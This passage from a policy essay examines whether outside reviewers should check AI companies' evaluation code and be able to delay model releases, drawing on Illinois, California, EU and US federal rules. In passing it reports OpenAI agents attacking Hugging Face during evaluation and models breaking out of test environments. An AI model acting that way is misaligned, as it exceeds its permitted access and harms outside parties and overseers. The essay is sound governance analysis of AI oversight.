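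The phrase "including source code" appears in a sentence about access to the model, so a company could argue that the phrase does not cover the harness and grader. But Article 91 also allows the Commission to demand information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission would have a good case for demanding the harness and grader on that basis, because it can hardly judge a test without knowing how the company graded it.

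The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a great deal for biological weapons tests, because few organisations can judge them. The Code does not explicitly entitle the outsiders to see the company's own evaluation code. Signatories report to the AI Office but do not have to wait for its approval. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

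#### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first state to require outside safety audits of the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in New York's amended RAISE Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, but New York's law doesn't require an audit.

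Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a company has published a safety policy and followed it. The policy must cover how the company sets thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The Act does not list evaluation code among the materials an auditor may see. An auditor could reasonably argue that, without the code, nobody can tell whether the company assessed its thresholds properly. A company might reply that the auditor need only confirm that an assessment took place.

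The company can also forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. This would protect secrets, but it would prevent the auditor from recomputing the score from the transcripts on a separate machine. Before the first audits in 2028, the state could help by publishing guidance that an audit of a threshold includes the harness, the grader and the analysis scripts.

The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. The Act covers only companies that take in more than $500 million a year, so a first fine of $1 million would be less than 0.2% of that. A company that expected a launch to earn far more than the fine could launch anyway and pay it, though the publicity might hurt the company more than the fine would.

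The Act sets one condition for release. From 1 January 2027, a covered company may not develop, deploy or operate one of these models in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement lists the company's offices, owners and contacts, not its test results, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

A published opinion could have some legal effect in Illinois, because the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that kept quoting the 44% after a reviewer had explained the mistake would struggle to rely on that exception.

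The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but the unredacted report and the auditor's working papers are exempt from Illinois's freedom of information law. Outsiders who suspected a weak audit could not get these documents through a freedom of information request, the kind of request that exposed the weak review at Duke.

The Act also doesn't protect whistleblowers who report to the auditor. It covers only safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company. An employee who told the auditor about two discarded test runs would have to look to other laws for protection. A simple amendment could add the auditor, and the dismissals at OpenAI show why staff might want that protection.

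#### California, the White House and Congress

California regulates auditors but does not make companies hire them. Under *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law gives these organisations no right of access to a company's systems. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, an audit that follows the law's standards is relevant but not conclusive, so a company has some reason to pay for one.

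On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to meet some of the deadlines about a year early. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), the order also raises the possibility of placing these organisations inside leading AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch", though neither is required yet.

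The White House accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which is supposed to make sure that the company fixes any problems. The committee could choose to hold back a release, but the accord does not require it to. The accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore keep its promise even if the auditor never examined the grader.

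The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set national rules for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors want to avoid rules that differ from state to state. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

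Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a framework under which independent auditors would verify that a developer meets federal safeguards before it releases a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers would have to give the auditors the access they need to assess risks. Problems in evaluation code could block a release only if the federal standards covered the code.

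Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers a draft bill that would let a federal judge order a halt to a dangerous model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* explains that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department could then ask the judge for the order. The danger would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A corrected score of 52% on a hacking test would be very unlikely to prove such a risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

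By mid-October, Congress had not passed any AI law. The US government can still interrupt a company's plans, as it did when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

### How long a release would wait

A review holds up a launch only if it takes longer than the time left after the final test results:

delay = time the review takes after the final results − time from those results to the planned launch

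If the answer is negative, there is no delay. Suppose the results arrive one week before the launch. SecureBio had only four days to test GPT-6 Astra, so companies seem to leave outside testing until late.

| Length of review | Example of that length | Delay to the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Second stage of the board proposed earlier | None |
| 3 weeks | METR's review of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 | 2 weeks |
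| 4 weeks | The usual minimum for an independent evaluation under the AEF-1 standard | 3 weeks |
| 11 weeks | METR's assessment of AI progress at Anthropic | 10 weeks |

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out about seven weeks apart. At that pace, a ten-week delay would leave the company with its next model ready before it could release the current one. A delay of two or three weeks would be expensive but manageable.

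Much of the review can be done before the end. A company usually reuses its harness and graders, so a reviewer could examine them months ahead and later read only the changes. Only the checks on the transcripts and the score would have to wait until the evaluation had run. If the company kept training the model after the tests, it would have to repeat some of those tests on the final checkpoint.

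The long delays would come when the reviewer found an error. Repairing a grader and rerunning 200 hacking tasks might take weeks, but the company would otherwise have relied on a wrong score. A fair estimate of how much a gate delays releases should separate these delays from the time reviewers spend on evaluations that turn out to be sound.

#### Use inside the company

A check before public release would come too late for some risks. Companies often use a model internally before they sell it, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time. An internal model may also have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's code than the version customers use.

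The Illinois Act defines deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company. For internal use, it separately requires the company to send the state a summary of its risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. With releases every seven weeks, the state might first read about the risks of using a model internally after the public had started using it.

Reviewers could deal with this by checking the evaluation code before the company makes a new model widely available internally. The company would still need to run the model to test it, but it could limit the model to a small team and a sealed test environment until reviewers had checked the results relevant to a threshold.

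### Arguments over a veto

Baggerly and Coombes had found the main errors in Duke's models before the first patient enrolled, but they could not stop the trials. If reviewers could delay or block an AI release, a correct finding would have an effect while it still mattered. A company's engineers would also have a reason to find broken graders quickly, months before the review, because one might hold up the launch.

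The case for letting reviewers delay or block a release is strongest for models that anyone can download. If Anthropic discovers a mistake after a launch, it can switch the model off or tighten its filters. A company that has published a model's weights cannot take back the copies, so an auditor who finds a mistake a year later can only record it.

The most common objection to a gate is that it delays releases, which can harm more than a company's competitive position. A new model may be safer than the one it replaces. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 broke out of test environments less often than its predecessor, so delaying it would have kept customers on a model that behaved worse. Defenders would also have waited longer for a model that was better at finding bugs. A reviewer should therefore compare the new model with what people already use, and could let a company release it with the stricter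 safeguards that a higher score would require. In the hacking example, the company could launch on time if it treated the model as above the threshold until the recheck was finished.

Reviewers might also take too long because they expect more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one. US drug regulation limits such delays by setting a deadline. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. The agency can do so if the application lacks necessary information, so a company gains nothing by sending incomplete files. A board that reviews evaluation code could work the same way with a shorter deadline. This would be a weaker safeguard than requiring the board's approval for every release, because an overworked board might let a bad evaluation through.

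Capture is harder to prevent. Companies have far more reason to influence a reviewer who can block a launch than one who can only publish a report. Large companies might also support complicated rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The independence rules described earlier would help protect reviewers from influence, and the revenue limit in Illinois reduces the danger to smaller rivals.

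The government could also misuse the power to block releases. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend models in June. Whatever the merits of those decisions, a company in a dispute with the government would have reason to fear an official who could refuse its next release. Anthropic's draft bill deals with this by requiring a judge's order and forbidding other agencies to suspend a model. Anthropic has an interest in that rule, but the rule would protect every other company too. Officials who refuse a release because of faulty code should have to name the fault and show how it changes the score, so that a court or a second reviewer can check their claim.

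Opponents can fairly point out that there are too few reviewers. If each of the six companies in the White House accord released a model every seven weeks, which is probably an overestimate, there would be about 45 reviews a year. That would keep about three teams busy all year if each review took one team three weeks, or about ten teams if each took 11 weeks. Reviewing that many models is possible, but launches would bunch together, and few teams could judge a biology test.

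The reviewers would also need computing power. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. A reviewer with the power to block a company's releases could not depend on that company for free credits.

Companies worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets or dangerous test questions. On-site review reduces that risk but makes the reviewer somewhat less independent, since the company supplies the machines. Letting reviewers bring software that the company can inspect but not change would be a reasonable compromise. Secrecy is a good reason to control how people review the code, but it doesn't justify skipping the review.

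Approval could also give people false confidence. The public might think that a model is safe because its evaluation code works, and a company could quote the approval in court. SB 813 partly addresses this by preventing an audit from settling a lawsuit and requiring the state to announce that its criteria are not an endorsement of any model. A board could go further by keeping words such as "safe" out of its certificates. But most people who read a headline about an approval will not read the certificate, so some false confidence is likely under any system.

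On balance, the arguments support a narrow gate. It would apply when a company relies on an evaluation to avoid adding safeguards, and it would have a short deadline and a right of appeal. Yearly audits would be enough for other evaluations. A gate on every benchmark score would occupy scarce reviewers with scores that matter only for advertising.

### Who would approve the reviewers

When Illinois senators debated their audit bill, the Republican leader, John Curran, said he could see nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, CNHI reported. Lawmakers later amended the bill, and the final Act requires auditors to have competence and experience of employing or contracting with people who know AI safety, but not a licence. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That is true of judging whether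 a safety policy is adequate, but much less true of checking whether a script counted crashed runs as failures.

California will have two levels of approval for auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits covered by AB 1405 must register with the state, according to CalMatters. The law covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it might not cover reviews that companies accept voluntarily, such as METR's. Auditors who want a stronger credential can apply for designation under SB 813.

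To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, its qualifications and a description of its services and procedures. The GAO got its fake review board registered with a similar form, so California should at least confirm that the people named in an application exist and have done the work they claim. A fake organisation would probably find it harder to get designated under SB 813, because applicants must provide documents that let the agency verify their claims. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending an organisation over poor work, false statements or conflicts of interest.

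BSA, a software industry group, argues that it is premature for one state to create its own framework for these organisations. Different rules in every state would waste reviewers' time. But SB 813 requires the agency to follow existing auditing standards where practicable, and Congress could take years to act. A bigger risk is that companies will shape the criteria. The working groups that advise the agency must include engineers from competing AI companies, as well as AI safety experts. Excluding the engineers would be a mistake because they know how evaluation code fails, but the agency should publish what each side proposed.

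SB 813 does not require the agency to inspect a sample of finished audits. US financial auditors face a much stricter system under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron. Its inspectors examine firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They read the auditor's working papers on selected audits, and the board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and can overturn its decisions.

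Some advocates of AI audits have proposed an equivalent overseer. It could check a completed review of evaluation code by regrading some of the same transcripts to see whether the reviewer had missed anything. It could also give every reviewer the planted-fault test suggested earlier and publish the results. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so the overseer could probably carry out yearly inspections of all those that review American companies. AB 1405 would help because it requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

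The comparison with accounting is limited because financial auditors work to detailed standards, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure a model's abilities. An overseer that enforced one method too early might punish reviewers who had found a better one. It could begin by checking for mistakes that do not depend on the method, such as missing runs, wrong sums and graders that reject correct answers. It could wait to set rules for elicitation until evaluators had better evidence about which methods work.
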